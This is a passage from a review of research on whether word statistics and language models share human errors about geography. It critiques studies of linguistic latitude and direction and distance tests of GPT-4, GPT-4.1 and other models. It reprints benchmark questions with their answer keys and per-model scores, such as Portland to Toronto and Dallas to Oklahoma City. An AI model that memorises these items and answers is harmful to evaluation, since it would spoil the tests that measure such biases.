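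Shared errors are much easier to see in estimates of population. The students' guesses at each city's population correlated at only 0.51 with the census figures, but at 0.67 to 0.69 with how often the newspapers mentioned the city. On average, the students guessed 1.67 million for Boston, which had 574,000 people in the study's figures, and 798,000 for San Antonio, which had 936,000. Boston appeared 1,679 times in the New York Times sample, and San Antonio 127 times.

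This looks like good evidence that people judge a city's size by how often they hear about it, though the result may be partly due to how the answers were scored. The census counted only people within the city limits, and greater Boston is far larger. Some students may have been estimating the population of the whole urban area, which newspapers also write about.

### Placing unknown towns from known ones

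People can combine what they read with locations they already know. Someone who knows where San Francisco and Oakland are, and reads about Hayward in the same passage, can guess that Hayward is in the Bay Area. *Grounding the Ungrounded* (Recchia and Louwerse, 2014) tested how well this works.

They first improved the older method by leaving out short documents, which raised the fit to more than 0.6 for all three newspapers. They chose the settings by how well they worked on the same 50 cities, so this result probably overstates the improvement somewhat. Then they fixed 49 of the cities at their true locations and used the text only to place the fiftieth, repeating this for each city. The best average fit was about the same, 0.68 compared with 0.66, but it depended much less on the settings.

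The most accurate method used a trillion words of web text and the true locations of 1,283 American towns. To find the towns most closely associated with an unknown city, Recchia and Louwerse used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

P(x) and P(y) are the frequencies of the two names in the text, and P(x, y) is how often they occur together. PMI is high if two names occur together more often than expected from their separate frequencies. Suppose "Memphis" occurs 1,000 times in a million words, "Nashville" 500 times and "New York" 50,000 times. If Memphis occurs with Nashville 50 times and with New York 100 times, New York has the higher raw count, but its PMI with Memphis is only log₂ 2, or 1, compared with log₂ 100, or about 6.6, for Nashville.

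For each unknown city, they took up to 20 of the highest-scoring towns, discarded any more than 600 miles from the centre of the group, and averaged the latitudes and longitudes of the rest. The fit with the true map was between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the number of towns.

So even very simple statistics can place a city quite well if the locations of the other cities are already known. The averaging in the last step tends to put a coastal city too far inland, because most of its neighbours are on the inland side. This resembles the pull towards a regional average in people's estimates, but here the method itself produces the distortion.

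Recchia and Louwerse also compared their maps with the placements of the same Memphis students. The typical correlation rose from about 0.55 for text alone to 0.77 for the most accurate method. They take this as a sign that people combine language with other spatial knowledge, which is plausible. But the maps that matched the students best were also the most accurate, and the students were fairly accurate, so a test of distortions has to look at the places where both the maps and the students are wrong.

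### Linguistic latitude

A model that answers "northeast" has to connect places with the words for directions, which a map with no north can't do. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, found a simple way to measure that connection. They used fastText, a collection of ready-made static word embeddings in many languages, and defined

linguistic latitude = cos(city, North) − cos(city, South)

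linguistic longitude = cos(city, East) − cos(city, West)

If a city's name has a cosine of 0.30 with "North" and 0.25 with "South", its linguistic latitude is the difference, 0.05. This calculation uses no maps or coordinates. A positive value means that writers use the city's name in contexts more like those of "North" than those of "South".

The researchers computed both scores for 25 European capitals in English, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Dutch and Norwegian. True latitude accounted for 24 percent of the variation in linguistic latitude (R² = 0.24), and true longitude for 10 percent of the variation in linguistic longitude. The relation is very unlikely to be due to chance, and in that sense the paper is right that language yields geography "with high confidence". But the scores would make a poor map, because true position leaves at least three quarters of the variation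 in each unexplained.

The capitals are also a weak test of how word statistics place individual cities, because each is in a different country. A capital could get a high linguistic latitude just because people write about its country as part of northern Europe. To separate the city's effect from the country's, researchers would need several cities per country, preferably including some whose latitudes are unusual for their country, as Portland's and Toronto's are.

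Gatti and colleagues then ran the most direct test so far of whether word statistics carry human distortions, by checking whether the errors in the linguistic map match those in people's heads. In their second experiment, 43 Italian students saw pairs of city names and pressed a key for the more northern city as fast as they could. The 11 cities, all Italian, ranged from Milan to Palermo. The researchers tried to predict the students' speed and accuracy from the difference between the cities' true latitudes and, separately, from the difference between their linguistic latitudes.

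In the third experiment, 41 students saw a blank outline map of Italy with a red dot and chose which of two cities the dot marked. This time, the predictions used both latitude and longitude.

| Task and measure | R² from true positions | R² from linguistic positions | Better model, with AIC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the northern city, accuracy | 0.29 | 0.23 | True positions, at least 11 |
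| Choosing the northern city, response time | 0.05 | 0.07 | Linguistic positions, at least 17 |
| Naming the dot, accuracy | 0.03 | 0.02 | True positions, at least 6 |
| Naming the dot, response time | 0.02 | 0.01 | Linguistic positions, at least 2.2 |

AIC, the Akaike information criterion, scores how badly a statistical model fits and adds a penalty for complexity. The competing models here were equally complex, so a gap of 17 means the better one made the data about 4,900 times as probable, while a gap of 2.2 means only about three times. In the map task, therefore, language had only a slight lead on response time by this measure, and its R² was lower. Linguistic longitude predicted neither speed nor accuracy in that task.

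### Slower answers are not displaced answers

Gatti and colleagues conclude that language accounts for the specific distortions in people's judgments. Their analysis can't support that because it dropped the sign of each difference. An invented example shows why the sign matters. In both pairs, the first city is truly one degree north of the second.

| Pair | Linguistic latitude, first city minus second | Absolute difference | Prediction from the absolute difference | Prediction if people share the text's error |
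|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text has the right order | +0.04 | 0.04 | Fast and accurate | Mostly right |
| Text has the wrong order | −0.04 | 0.04 | Fast and accurate | Mostly wrong |

If people's mental maps had the same distortions as the text, people should confidently choose the wrong city in the second pair. The absolute difference instead predicts that they will do equally well on both pairs. The experiments show that people are faster and more accurate when two cities are far apart in linguistic latitude, but not that people place a city too far north when its linguistic latitude is too high.

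The researchers also analysed response times only for correct answers, so the result that most favours language excludes all the mistakes. Accuracy does include them, and true latitude predicted accuracy better than language did in both experiments.

Perhaps linguistic latitude predicts speed because it works as a regional label. Italians commonly talk about the North and the South as two parts of the country with different economies and ways of life, so a score built from those two words may mostly reflect which part a city belongs to. If Italian students answer quickly whenever one city is in the North and the other in the South, as Maki's subjects did with cities in different states, a regional label would predict their speed better than degrees of latitude, even if the text contained no errors.

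Chance features of a few names could also have affected the results, because the second experiment depends entirely on the linguistic latitudes of 11 cities. The data are public, so other researchers could rerun the analysis with signed differences and with region as a separate predictor. They would need enough city pairs whose linguistic latitudes are in the wrong order, preferably from a larger set.

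### Distances from Milan and between stations

A later study, *Decomposing geographical judgments into spatial, temporal and linguistic components* (Gatti, Anceresi and colleagues, 2024), improved on one part of this design by putting true distance, travel time by train and linguistic distance into the same statistical model, to measure what each predicted beyond the other two. Linguistic distance was 1 minus the cosine between the vectors for a city's name and "Milano". Across 67 Italian cities, it correlated with true distance from Milan at 0.46.

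Fifty-eight students then saw pairs of cities drawn from a set of 12 and chose the city closer to Milan. They were right 84 percent of the time. True distance was by far the best predictor. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference between the true distances multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.9, compared with 1.2 for linguistic distance. Linguistic distance had only just significant effects on accuracy and speed, and train time had no detectable effect. The researchers again used absolute differences, so the results show how these factors relate to a question's difficulty but leave the direction of any mistake unknown.

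The paper contains a good example of an error that a signed test could detect. "Milano" has a cosine of 0.638 with "Roma" and 0.633 with "Bergamo", although Bergamo is about 50 kilometres from Milan and Rome is nearly ten times as far. Gatti and colleagues attribute this to Milan and Rome both being large cities that people write about in similar ways. If people based their distance estimates on such statistics, they should sometimes think that Rome is closer to Milan than Bergamo is. Italians seem very unlikely to make this mistake, but the experiment could not test this because Bergamo was not among its 12 cities.

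Word statistics carry almost no information about where things are within a single city. *A map of words* (Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied both measures to underground stations in Berlin, London, Madrid, Milan and Paris. Linguistic distance rose with true distance in every city except Madrid, where the trend was negligible. But with more than 1,000 stations and over 100,000 pairs, even tiny effects are statistically significant. The published statistics imply that linguistic latitude accounted for about 0.7 percent of the variation in true latitude, and linguistic longitude for about 0.4 percent of the variation in true longitude.

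Ambiguous names, such as "Angel" for a London station, are probably part of the reason. People also write less about stations than about capitals, so there is less text to learn from.

The London analysis came close to testing inheritance. The official Underground map straightens lines and changes distances to make the network easier to read. If the text had matched this map better than the real city, that would have suggested that a simplification made by people had entered language. The text matched both about equally well, but station positions on the official map correlated with the true ones at 0.95 in each direction, so there was very little distortion to detect.

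### Whether text shapes memory or memory shapes text

Even if a signed test found the same errors in people's memories and in text, the cause would still be uncertain. Readers could pick up the errors from text, or writers could put errors from their own memories into it. The same facts about the world, such as which cities trade with each other, could also shape both memory and text.

Louwerse and Zwaan suggest that speakers' knowledge of the world affects which names they use together, and that readers then rebuild some of that knowledge from the words. They acknowledge that this is speculative.

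Most of the experiments since then concern the influence of language on people. The best use fictional places, which nobody can have visited or seen on a map. Anceresi and colleagues describe a study in which people read that fictional cities were politically similar and then assumed they were close together. The experimenters controlled the text, so it must have affected the judgment. Border bias could plausibly arise the same way, since cities in the same country are usually more alike politically.

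The preprint *Language statistics shape spatial processing* examines names alone, without descriptions. In more than 40,000 real cities across five European countries, the letters in a city's name carry information about where it is. For example, a French name ending in "-ac" suggests the southwest. When people had to place invented names, their answers followed these patterns, and the result held for American and Mexican cities too. *Pseudogeografia* (Gatti, Rinaldi and Vecchi, 2024) also reports that people's guesses about invented names matched the predictions of language models trained on real ones.

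Unlike the response times, these are answers about location, and they fall where the linguistic model predicts. They do not yet show that prose distorts memory. A person could learn where names ending in "-ac" belong from a map of France, without reading about the places. Guessing the location of an unknown place from its name is also a sensible inference, which would become an error only if it also changed where the person located places they already knew.

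In *Exploring Systematic Spatial Association Effects Arising from Language Experience Alone*, Tsaregorodtseva, Rinaldi and Marelli (2025) tested whether word statistics affect spatial behaviour when geography isn't involved. They scored 2,080 English nouns and verbs by how much closer each was to words like "up" than to words like "down". The score accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in people's ratings of how strongly the words suggested up or down. In a second task, people dragged nouns to a target at the top or bottom of the screen, depending on whether the noun was abstract or concrete. Downward movements were slower for nouns that the score associated with "up", but the effect only just reached significance (p = 0.045).

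In *Language-Driven Spatial Memory* (2026), Tsaregorodtseva, Marelli and colleagues plan to test memory itself. People will walk through a virtual garden, memorise the positions of two labelled objects and later mark them on a map. If "hammer" is associated with "north" in the text, the researchers expect people to remember a hammer's position better when it lies to the north. Their stated predictions are again about speed and accuracy, but the marked positions could also reveal a real displacement, with people remembering the hammer as farther north than it was.

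Some evidence also suggests that people fall back on language when other information is hard to use. In an experiment by Tillman and colleagues, summarised by Gatti and colleagues, people saw the names of two American cities one above the other and judged whether the cities were close together. How often the names occurred together in text affected response times only when the southern city was on top, the reverse of the cities' positions on a map. Anceresi (2026), in *From Experience to Meaning*, reports that people without visual experience are more sensitive to patterns in word use, as one would expect if language makes up for what they cannot see. But in a master's thesis at the University of Pavia, Catalano tested whether the space between two words looks smaller when their meanings are related, and found only a slight trend.

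Hardly any of these studies measure whether writers put their own errors into text, which matters more for language models than how text influences readers. Tolkien drew maps of Middle-earth, and word statistics from his novels recover some of its geography, so a writer's spatial knowledge can enter a text. But the novels can't show what happens to a writer's mistakes, because whatever Tolkien believed about Middle-earth was true.

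Word statistics for real places can also look distorted when no writer is mistaken. People in two cities on the same side of a border usually have more dealings with each other than with people across it. They share a government, newspapers and a football league. When writers accurately report these ties, word statistics will make the two cities look closer together than an equally distant pair on opposite sides, which is border bias.

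## Do language models make the same direction and distance errors as people?

Researchers can ask a language model which way Toronto is from Portland, whereas they have to turn word counts into a map before comparing them with people's judgments. Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf put such questions to models in two small studies in 2024, which still provide most of the direct evidence on whether models make people's mistakes about real places. The models they tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro) have all been superseded, so the results describe early chatbots.

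### Fourteen questions about direction

For the first study, Fulman and colleagues wrote 14 questions asking for the intercardinal direction from one well-known place to another. They asked three models each question ten times, starting afresh each time. They thought the positions of the surrounding states, countries or continents would suggest the wrong answer to seven "suspect" questions. The other seven were controls. The scores below are correct answers out of ten, and the angle is how far the true direction lies from due north, south, east or west.

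| Route | Key | Angle | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 | Usual wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspect** | | | | | | |
| Wilmington to Philadelphia | NE | 35° | 0 | 10 | 5 | NW |
| San Diego to Reno | NW | 17° | 8 | 2 | 0 | NE |
| Memphis to Milwaukee | NE | 12° | 0 | 10 | 0 | NW |
| Tijuana to San Antonio | SE | 11° | 3 | 1 | 0 | NE |
| Portland to Toronto | SE | 4° | 0 | 0 | 0 | NE |
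| Monaco to Chicago | SW | 2° | 0 | 0 | 0 | NW |
| Rome to Philadelphia | SW | 2° | 0 | 0 | 0 | NW |
| **Control** | | | | | | |
| Dallas to San Antonio | SW | 23° | 10 | 10 | 10 | none |
| San Antonio to Houston | NE | 9° | 10 | 10 | 4 | SE |
| Minneapolis to Chicago | SE | 37° | 10 | 10 | 10 | none |
| Santo Domingo to Miami | NW | 38° | 10 | 10 | 10 | none |
| Havana to Philadelphia | NE | 20° | 0 | 10 | 8 | NW |
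| New York to Quito | SW | 6° | 10 | 0 | 10 | SE |
| Lisbon to New York | NW | 2° | 10 | 10 | 10 | none |

GPT-4 got 32.9 percent of the suspect answers right and 85.7 percent of the controls. GPT-3.5 scored 15.7 and 85.7 percent, and Llama-2 scored 7.1 and 88.6 percent. The effect looks large and is in the direction we would expect from the human studies.

It is safer to treat each model's 140 answers as 14 observations, because repeating a question usually produced the same answer. In 35 of the 42 combinations of model and question, the ten answers were either all right or all wrong.

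The published overall accuracies are also too low, because they were calculated by dividing by 150 answers, while 14 questions asked ten times make 140. GPT-4's 83 correct answers give an accuracy of 59.3 percent, not 55.3. The same correction raises GPT-3.5 from 47.3 to 50.7 percent and Llama-2 from 44.7 to 47.9. It doesn't affect the comparison between suspect questions and controls.

### Three answers that may have been right

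A more serious problem is what "direction" means over thousands of kilometres. The angles in the table fit a constant compass direction. The initial great-circle bearing, the direction in which the shortest path sets out, comes from a different formula:

θ = atan2(sin Δλ cos φ₂, cos φ₁ sin φ₂ − sin φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ)

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of the start and the destination, and Δλ is the destination's longitude minus the start's. The function atan2 is an inverse tangent that uses the signs of both inputs to distinguish northeast from southwest. The result θ is in degrees clockwise from north.

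Portland is at 45.52° north and 122.67° west, and Toronto at 43.65° north and 79.38° west, so Δλ is 43.29°. The first input is 0.686 × 0.724, or 0.496. The second is 0.701 × 0.690 − 0.713 × 0.724 × 0.728, or about 0.108. Both are positive, so the bearing is in the northeast quarter, at about 78°.

| Route | Constant compass direction | Initial great-circle bearing | Models' usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
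| Portland to Toronto | 93° (southeast) | 78° (northeast) | Northeast |
| Monaco to Chicago | 268° (southwest) | 305° (northwest) | Northwest |
| Rome to Philadelphia | 268° (southwest) | 301° (northwest) | Northwest |

On all three routes, the models' usual "wrong" answer is correct under the great-circle definition. For the other eleven questions, both definitions give the same answer.

The models probably did not calculate a great-circle bearing before giving a one-word reply. They may have picked up such bearings from websites that list the distance and bearing between cities, though nobody seems to have checked. But a test of human error should not depend on questions with two defensible answers, and these three are the only suspect questions on which every model scored zero.

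Without them, the suspect scores rise to 57.5 percent for GPT-4, 27.5 for GPT-3.5 and 12.5 for Llama-2. All three are still well below the control scores, so the answer key can't explain the whole gap.

Asking the questions in the opposite direction would have easily avoided the ambiguity. Both definitions give northwest from Toronto to Portland, at 273 and 289 degrees, and northeast from Chicago to Monaco and from Philadelphia to Rome. A model that answered "southeast" for Philadelphia to Rome would be making the same mistake as most of Tversky's students under either definition.

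The Rome and Monaco questions would be poor evidence of hierarchical bias even if no one disputed the answer key. Fulman and colleagues count alignment as a form of hierarchical bias, but a model that reasoned from the true positions of the continents would get both questions right.

### Errors that could be habits

Four of the suspect questions (Toronto, Tijuana, Monaco and Rome) and two of the controls (San Antonio to Houston and Lisbon to New York) involve directions that are almost due east or west. The answer key gives a southern answer for all four suspect questions and a northern one for both controls, so a model that chose the northern option whenever it was unsure would fail the four suspect questions and pass both controls. GPT-4 nearly did this, scoring 0, 1, 0 and 0 on the suspect questions and 10 on each control. GPT-3.5 did much the same, but Llama-2 broke the pattern by mostly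 answering "southeast" for Houston.

Such a habit could arise just because "northwest" and "northeast" are common words in American English. It would then be a learning artifact, and the questions can't distinguish it from a belief that Canada is north of the United States.

On the remaining suspect questions, the models had to choose between east and west. GPT-4 got Wilmington and Memphis right every time but Reno only twice in ten, while GPT-3.5 got Wilmington and Memphis wrong every time and Reno right eight times in ten. GPT-3.5 may have tended to answer "northwest" to any question about a place to the north, which would explain why an older and generally weaker model did better on Reno, the most famous example of the bias, and worse on the other two. It also failed the Havana control, where its usual wrong answer was again "northwest". GPT-4 seems to have leaned towards "northeast",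 which is right for Wilmington, Memphis and Havana but wrong for Reno. If so, neither model's score on Reno is good evidence of what it had learned about Nevada.

Reno is also a weak test because it is a stock example in psychology textbooks and popular writing about mental maps, so the training text probably contains both the common mistake and its correction. A model that gets it right may just be repeating the textbook answer. Newer models may also have learned from Fulman's paper, since its appendices print all 14 questions and their answers.

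The Tijuana to San Antonio question provides the best evidence for hierarchical bias between countries. Mexico is south of the United States, but Tijuana is about three degrees north of San Antonio, and the direction is southeast by either definition. The three models gave the correct direction in only 4 of 30 answers and mostly said "northeast". Reasoning by country would be expected to produce this mistake, but so would a habit of answering "north".

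GPT-4's failure on New York to Quito may be a second case of this hierarchical bias, although the item was labeled a control. South America lies mostly east of North America, but Quito is slightly west of New York. An answer based only on the positions of the continents would therefore be "southeast", and GPT-4 never gave the right answer, "southwest". People who mistakenly picture South America directly below North America, as most of Tversky's students did, should get this item right, because they place South America's west coast below North America's.

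If we count Quito as suspect and leave out the three disputed routes, GPT-4 scores 46 percent on the suspect questions and 100 percent on the controls. Moving questions between groups after seeing the answers is bad practice, but it shows how much a result can depend on one label when there are so few questions.

### How much fourteen questions can show

The suspect questions are also harder for a reason unrelated to regions. Their directions average 12 degrees from the nearest axis, compared with 19 for the controls. If a model's estimates of city locations are roughly correct but noisy, it will make more mistakes when two cities are almost level. Fulman and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as this angle shrank, and that wrong answers usually got the main direction right. For example, the models almost always put Toronto east of Portland.

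Models and people both often make mistakes when comparing things that are close together. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, asked models to compare familiar things, such as countries by population, and found that accuracy was generally higher the farther apart the two were in the ranking. Forty people who had learned an artificial ordering showed the same pattern. This kind of noise would make a model unreliable about Toronto, but on its own it should produce a mixture of "northeast" and "southeast". The models gave the same wrong answer almost every time, so something else must have biased them, whether it was Toronto being in Canada or a preference for one word.

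Shuffling the labels tests whether the difference between the groups is larger than chance would produce. After dropping the three disputed routes, there are 330 ways to choose which four of the remaining eleven questions to call suspect. For GPT-4, 28 percent of these choices give the "suspect" questions a score at least as low as the real one. The figure is 3 percent for GPT-3.5 and under 1 percent for Llama-2. The gap is therefore fairly reliable for the two weaker models, but GPT-4's could easily be an accident of which questions the researchers wrote.

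Nobody has given people the same questions, in the same words, as the models. Stevens and Coupe's subjects, and Tversky's, could draw a line due east if they thought two places were at the same latitude. The models had to answer with only one of four diagonal directions. People restricted in this way might make more mistakes, or different ones. This would be easy enough to test, and until someone does, the models' error rates can't be compared with the subjects'.

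### Nearer cities and western cities

The second study, a workshop paper, also covers border, rotation and alignment bias. Fulman and colleagues first put ten of the direction questions to four models, including Gemini. GPT-4 did best, with 50 percent on the suspect questions and 100 percent on the controls. Gemini scored 34 percent on the suspect questions and 76 percent on the controls, and got no correct answers on one control, Santo Domingo to Miami. The original three models' scores match those in the first paper except on Tijuana, where GPT-4 rises from 1 to 3 and GPT-3.5 from 3 to 5.

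They then gave GPT-4 alone four questions on each of the other biases, again ten times each.

| Bias | Question | Correct answer | GPT-4, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border | Closer to Philadelphia: Pittsburgh or New Haven? | New Haven | 0 |
| Border | Closer to Dallas: Houston or Oklahoma City? | Oklahoma City | 0 |
| Border, control | Closer to Dallas: Houston or Austin? | Austin | 10 |
| Border, control | Closer to Philadelphia: Johnstown or Pittsburgh? | Johnstown | 10 |
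| Rotation | Further west: San Diego or Fresno? | Fresno | 0 |
| Rotation | Further west: Wilmington or Jacksonville, North Carolina? | Wilmington | 2 |
| Rotation, control | Further west: Wilmington or Morehead City, North Carolina? | Wilmington | 10 |
| Rotation, control | Further west: Los Angeles or San Francisco? | San Francisco | 5 |

The alignment questions were again Monaco to Chicago and Rome to Philadelphia, with Lisbon to New York and Madrid to Boston as controls. GPT-4 got the first two wrong every time and the controls right every time. But the initial great-circle bearing is northwest on all four routes. A model that always answered "northwest" for Atlantic crossings would also get the same scores.

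The border questions are a much better test because they involve no compass bearings and the answers are the same by road and in a straight line. Oklahoma City is about 306 kilometres from Dallas, which makes it 56 kilometres closer than Houston, at about 362. Austin, at about 293 kilometres, is 69 kilometres closer than Houston. Although these margins are similar, GPT-4 was always right about Austin and Houston, which are both in Texas like Dallas, and always wrong about Oklahoma City and Houston, where the comparison crosses a state border. Its mistake about Philadelphia was larger, since the paper puts New Haven about 250 kilometres away and Pittsburgh about 450.

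These errors match border bias in people, but they may have less to do with borders than with which cities are mentioned together. Writers often mention Dallas with Houston, and Philadelphia with Pittsburgh, and this association could make a model's distance estimates too short. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test cities that are in different states but often appear together in text, such as Philadelphia and New York. If GPT-4's estimates for those cities were accurate, or even too short, association would be the better explanation. Either way, it would be hard to call the error inherited, because writers who mention Dallas and Houston together have not said anything false about the distance.

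Asking which city is farther west is also clearer than asking about intercardinal directions. GPT-4's claim that San Diego is west of Fresno is a real error, and a natural one for anyone who pictures California's coast as running due north, but it could also come from the phrase "West Coast" alone. The Jacksonville question is less convincing because Wilmington is only about 47 kilometres farther west, and the best-known Jacksonville, in Florida, is west of both. The prompt did specify North Carolina, but models sometimes confuse a place with a more famous namesake.

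The comparison between Los Angeles and San Francisco is labelled a control but seems to test the same bias. If a model treated the coast as running straight north to south, it would put both cities at the same longitude and have to guess which is farther west. GPT-4 got 5 out of 10 right, although San Francisco is more than four degrees farther west.

Overall, the models answered 24 percent of the suspect questions and 87 percent of the controls correctly. Fulman and colleagues say that this is not a statistically valid measure of the biases. They planned to continue with border bias, using hundreds of cities.

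### One repeat, with a doubtful score

Only one published study seems to have repeated the test on a newer model. In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) asked GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, the 22 questions from the workshop paper. They asked each question once with only the place names and once with the coordinates of both places as well.

| Bias, suspect questions and controls together | Questions | Names only | With coordinates |
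|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 10 | 70% | 100% |
| Alignment | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Border | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Rotation | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Without coordinates, GPT-4.1 did about as well on the direction questions as GPT-4 had two years earlier. It scored 70 percent on the hierarchical set, compared with 75 percent for GPT-4, and both models scored 50 percent on the alignment set. The published results do not include scores for individual questions, but the alignment score is consistent with GPT-4.1 also answering "northwest" every time.

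The zeros are hard to believe. Each of these eight questions offered two cities, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right and would have only one chance in 256 of missing them all. Four of the eight were controls, and GPT-4 had answered three of those perfectly in 2024. With the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles in the prompt, GPT-4.1 only had to pick the city with more degrees west. A scoring fault seems much more likely than the deeper limits in spatial reasoning that Truong and colleagues suggest. They describe all 22 questions as tests of intercardinal direction, but the border and rotation questions ask for the name of a city. If their program accepted only directions as answers, it would have marked every city name wrong.

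Their account of the Toronto question is also odd, because the example they print gives the options as "northeast or northwest of Portland", leaving out "southeast". They may have shortened the question for the paper, but if GPT-4.1 received it in that form, no answer could match the original key.

To get perfect scores with coordinates, GPT-4.1 must have put Toronto southeast of Portland and Philadelphia southwest of Rome, so it compared latitudes instead of working out the shortest path, the great circle. Those answers would be wrong by the bearing formula that Truong and colleagues use elsewhere in the same paper. GPT-4.1 at least seems to understand the question as Fulman and his co-authors did, which makes it less likely that its answers without coordinates were great-circle bearings.

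No one seems to have repeated Fulman's test on a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem step by step before it answers. Truong and colleagues tested several such models on their own questions, mostly with the reasoning turned off or set low, but they used only GPT-4.1 for Fulman's questions. We therefore do not know how often a current model would put Toronto north of Portland, with or without reasoning.

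### Knowing the coordinates and using them

GPT-4 gave the wrong direction from Portland to Toronto even though it printed the correct coordinates. This is the only example Fulman and colleagues give of a model failing to use positions it could recall. They don't say how often this happened, so the evidence is largely anecdotal.

With the coordinates in the prompt, GPT-4.1 got all 14 direction questions right. It could compare two latitudes, which suggests that its mistakes when given only place names came from not retrieving the coordinates, retrieving them inaccurately, or answering without them.

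Bad retrieval could matter more than the anecdote about GPT-4 suggests. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) measured how far models' recalled coordinates were from the true ones. The average error was 215 kilometres for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 326 kilometres for a Qwen model of similar size. The average error on the study's separate test of spatial reasoning was under 35 kilometres. The north-south gaps that decide the Toronto, Rome and Monaco questions are all between 205 and 220 kilometres, so recall errors as large as these averages could easily reverse them. However, a few enormous mistakes can inflate an average, and a model probably does much better on Toronto than on an obscure town.

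Models rarely recall the coordinates of less famous places precisely. Truong and colleagues gave 14 models a city's name and one of its coordinates and asked for the other. On average, the answers were within a tenth of a degree 8.3 percent of the time. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 12.4 percent. Some of the names were ambiguous, which made the task harder. For example, one question was about a San Diego at ten degrees north, not the one in California.

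When asked which city was at a given pair of coordinates, the models named the right country between 59 and 97 percent of the time, but the right city at most 23 percent of the time. They often named a larger city nearby instead. For the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti in Nigeria, GPT-4.1 gave Akure, the capital of neighbouring Ondo State. Truong and colleagues count this as the right state, but Emure-Ekiti is in Ekiti State.

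These results fit the idea that a model uses the region's position when it lacks one for the place itself. This doesn't require strong reasoning. Qin and colleagues found that models with more than about ten billion parameters could combine two relationships in a prompt to infer a third. All the models of known size that Fulman tested are well above that threshold, so they could probably infer Toronto's position from Canada's.

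Reasoning at length should help a model replace this kind of guess with a calculation. In another experiment by Russin and colleagues, small networks learned one ordering thoroughly and then received a prompt that reversed it. They mostly followed the old ordering when they had to answer immediately, but followed the prompt when given enough reasoning steps. Longer chains of comparison needed more steps.

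A reasoning model that writes out both latitudes before answering will probably get the Toronto question right. The error would then matter less in practice, but the model might still associate Toronto with the north. To study that association, researchers need answers given both with and without reasoning, preferably from the same model.

### Larger tests of direction and distance

A few hundred pairs of places, chosen because their regions would mislead a model, would settle much of this. Existing sets of spatial questions are much larger, but they were designed to measure general ability, and their places were not chosen this way.

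Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited*, avoided real places. In a typical question, someone is walking south along the east shore of a lake, and the model must give the direction of the lake, which is west. The 5,760 questions come from six templates that vary the directions, the person and the means of travel. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) explains that once the first direction is fixed, only two are possible for the second. The questions therefore cover only 96 different situations, each worded in 60 ways.

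OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored 92 percent, the highest of 28 models. The best model in the researchers' previous study, a version of GPT-3.5, scored 60 percent, and guessing would give 12.5 percent. Reasoning seems to explain much of the improvement, since DeepSeek's reasoning model did far better than the ordinary model it was built from.

These mistakes are useful because the questions involve no real geography, so the models can't have inherited the errors from human misconceptions about it. All but one of the models were worse at intercardinal directions than at north, south, east and west, and Fulman's direction questions allowed only intercardinal answers. Among the intercardinal directions, o1 was most accurate on northwest and least accurate on southwest. On the Rome and Monaco questions, models answered "northwest" when the correct answer was "southwest". Other models showed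 different patterns, though, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet did better on southeast than on north. Accuracy also changed with whether the person in the question was walking or riding a unicycle, which should make no difference.

Cohn and Blackwell mention that people also find oblique directions harder, so models and people share a weakness that doesn't depend on mistaken text about places. They also suspect that GPT-4.5 had seen their questions before, because it got everything right on five templates and everything wrong on the sixth, which they found hard to explain otherwise.

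*GPSBench* contains 57,800 questions about real places across 17 tasks. In one task, models had to choose north, south, east or west as the direction from one city to another on the same continent, given only the cities' names. The average score was 52 percent, compared with 25 for guessing. GPT-4.1 got 65 percent, GPT-5.1 got 59, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 87. These scores are low for models with so much geographic knowledge, but the answer key may partly explain them.

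In a companion task, the models received coordinates instead of names. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9 percent when calculating a bearing in degrees, but only 70.7 percent when choosing one of the four directions, which should be easier. GPT-4.1 scored 97.5 and 47.5 percent. Truong and colleagues print an example in which the route runs from almost on the equator in East Africa to Portugal, and the answer key is "West". Their own formula gives a bearing of about 321 degrees, which is closer to north than to west. The key may come from comparing the raw differences, 42.7 degrees of longitude and 40.2 of latitude, without allowing for the way lines of longitude converge towards the poles. Elsewhere in the paper, the same two points appear in the opposite order and the answer is still "West", although the destination is then to the southeast.

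One doubtful example doesn't show that the whole answer key is wrong. But a model that can calculate a bearing almost perfectly should be able to name the nearest compass point, so a good share of these errors could be scoring artifacts.

Truong and colleagues also trained a Qwen model on their examples. Fulman and his co-authors had suggested a similar approach, training models on explicit spatial relationships, to reduce bias. After training, the Qwen model's score for directions between named cities fell from 42.5 to 22.9 percent, slightly worse than guessing. The drop may be a side effect of learning 17 tasks at once, or the training answers may have been unreliable.

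These problems affect distance less. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9 percent when calculating distances from given coordinates. In another task, models had to say which of four cities was closest to a fifth. GPT-5-mini scored 90 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 84 percent. But the cities came from all over the world, so the right answer was often the only one on the same continent as the fifth city. A model could do well by judging only by region, so the task can't reveal border bias.

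*GeoBenchmark* (Abayomi-Alli, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) asks about 809 electoral wards in English cities. It has 26,000 yes-or-no questions and 13,000 multiple-choice ones on direction, distance, and whether one area borders or contains another. Two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, got 52 to 63 percent right on questions about a single relationship and less than 35 percent on questions that combined three. They also tended to favour certain answer options regardless of the question. These scores are so close to guessing that it is hard to look for a pattern in the mistakes, and the distance questions depend on where the researchers drew the line between "near" and "far". The paper's introduction also mistakenly gives "Paris is west of Berlin", which is true, as an example of a false claim that a model might make.

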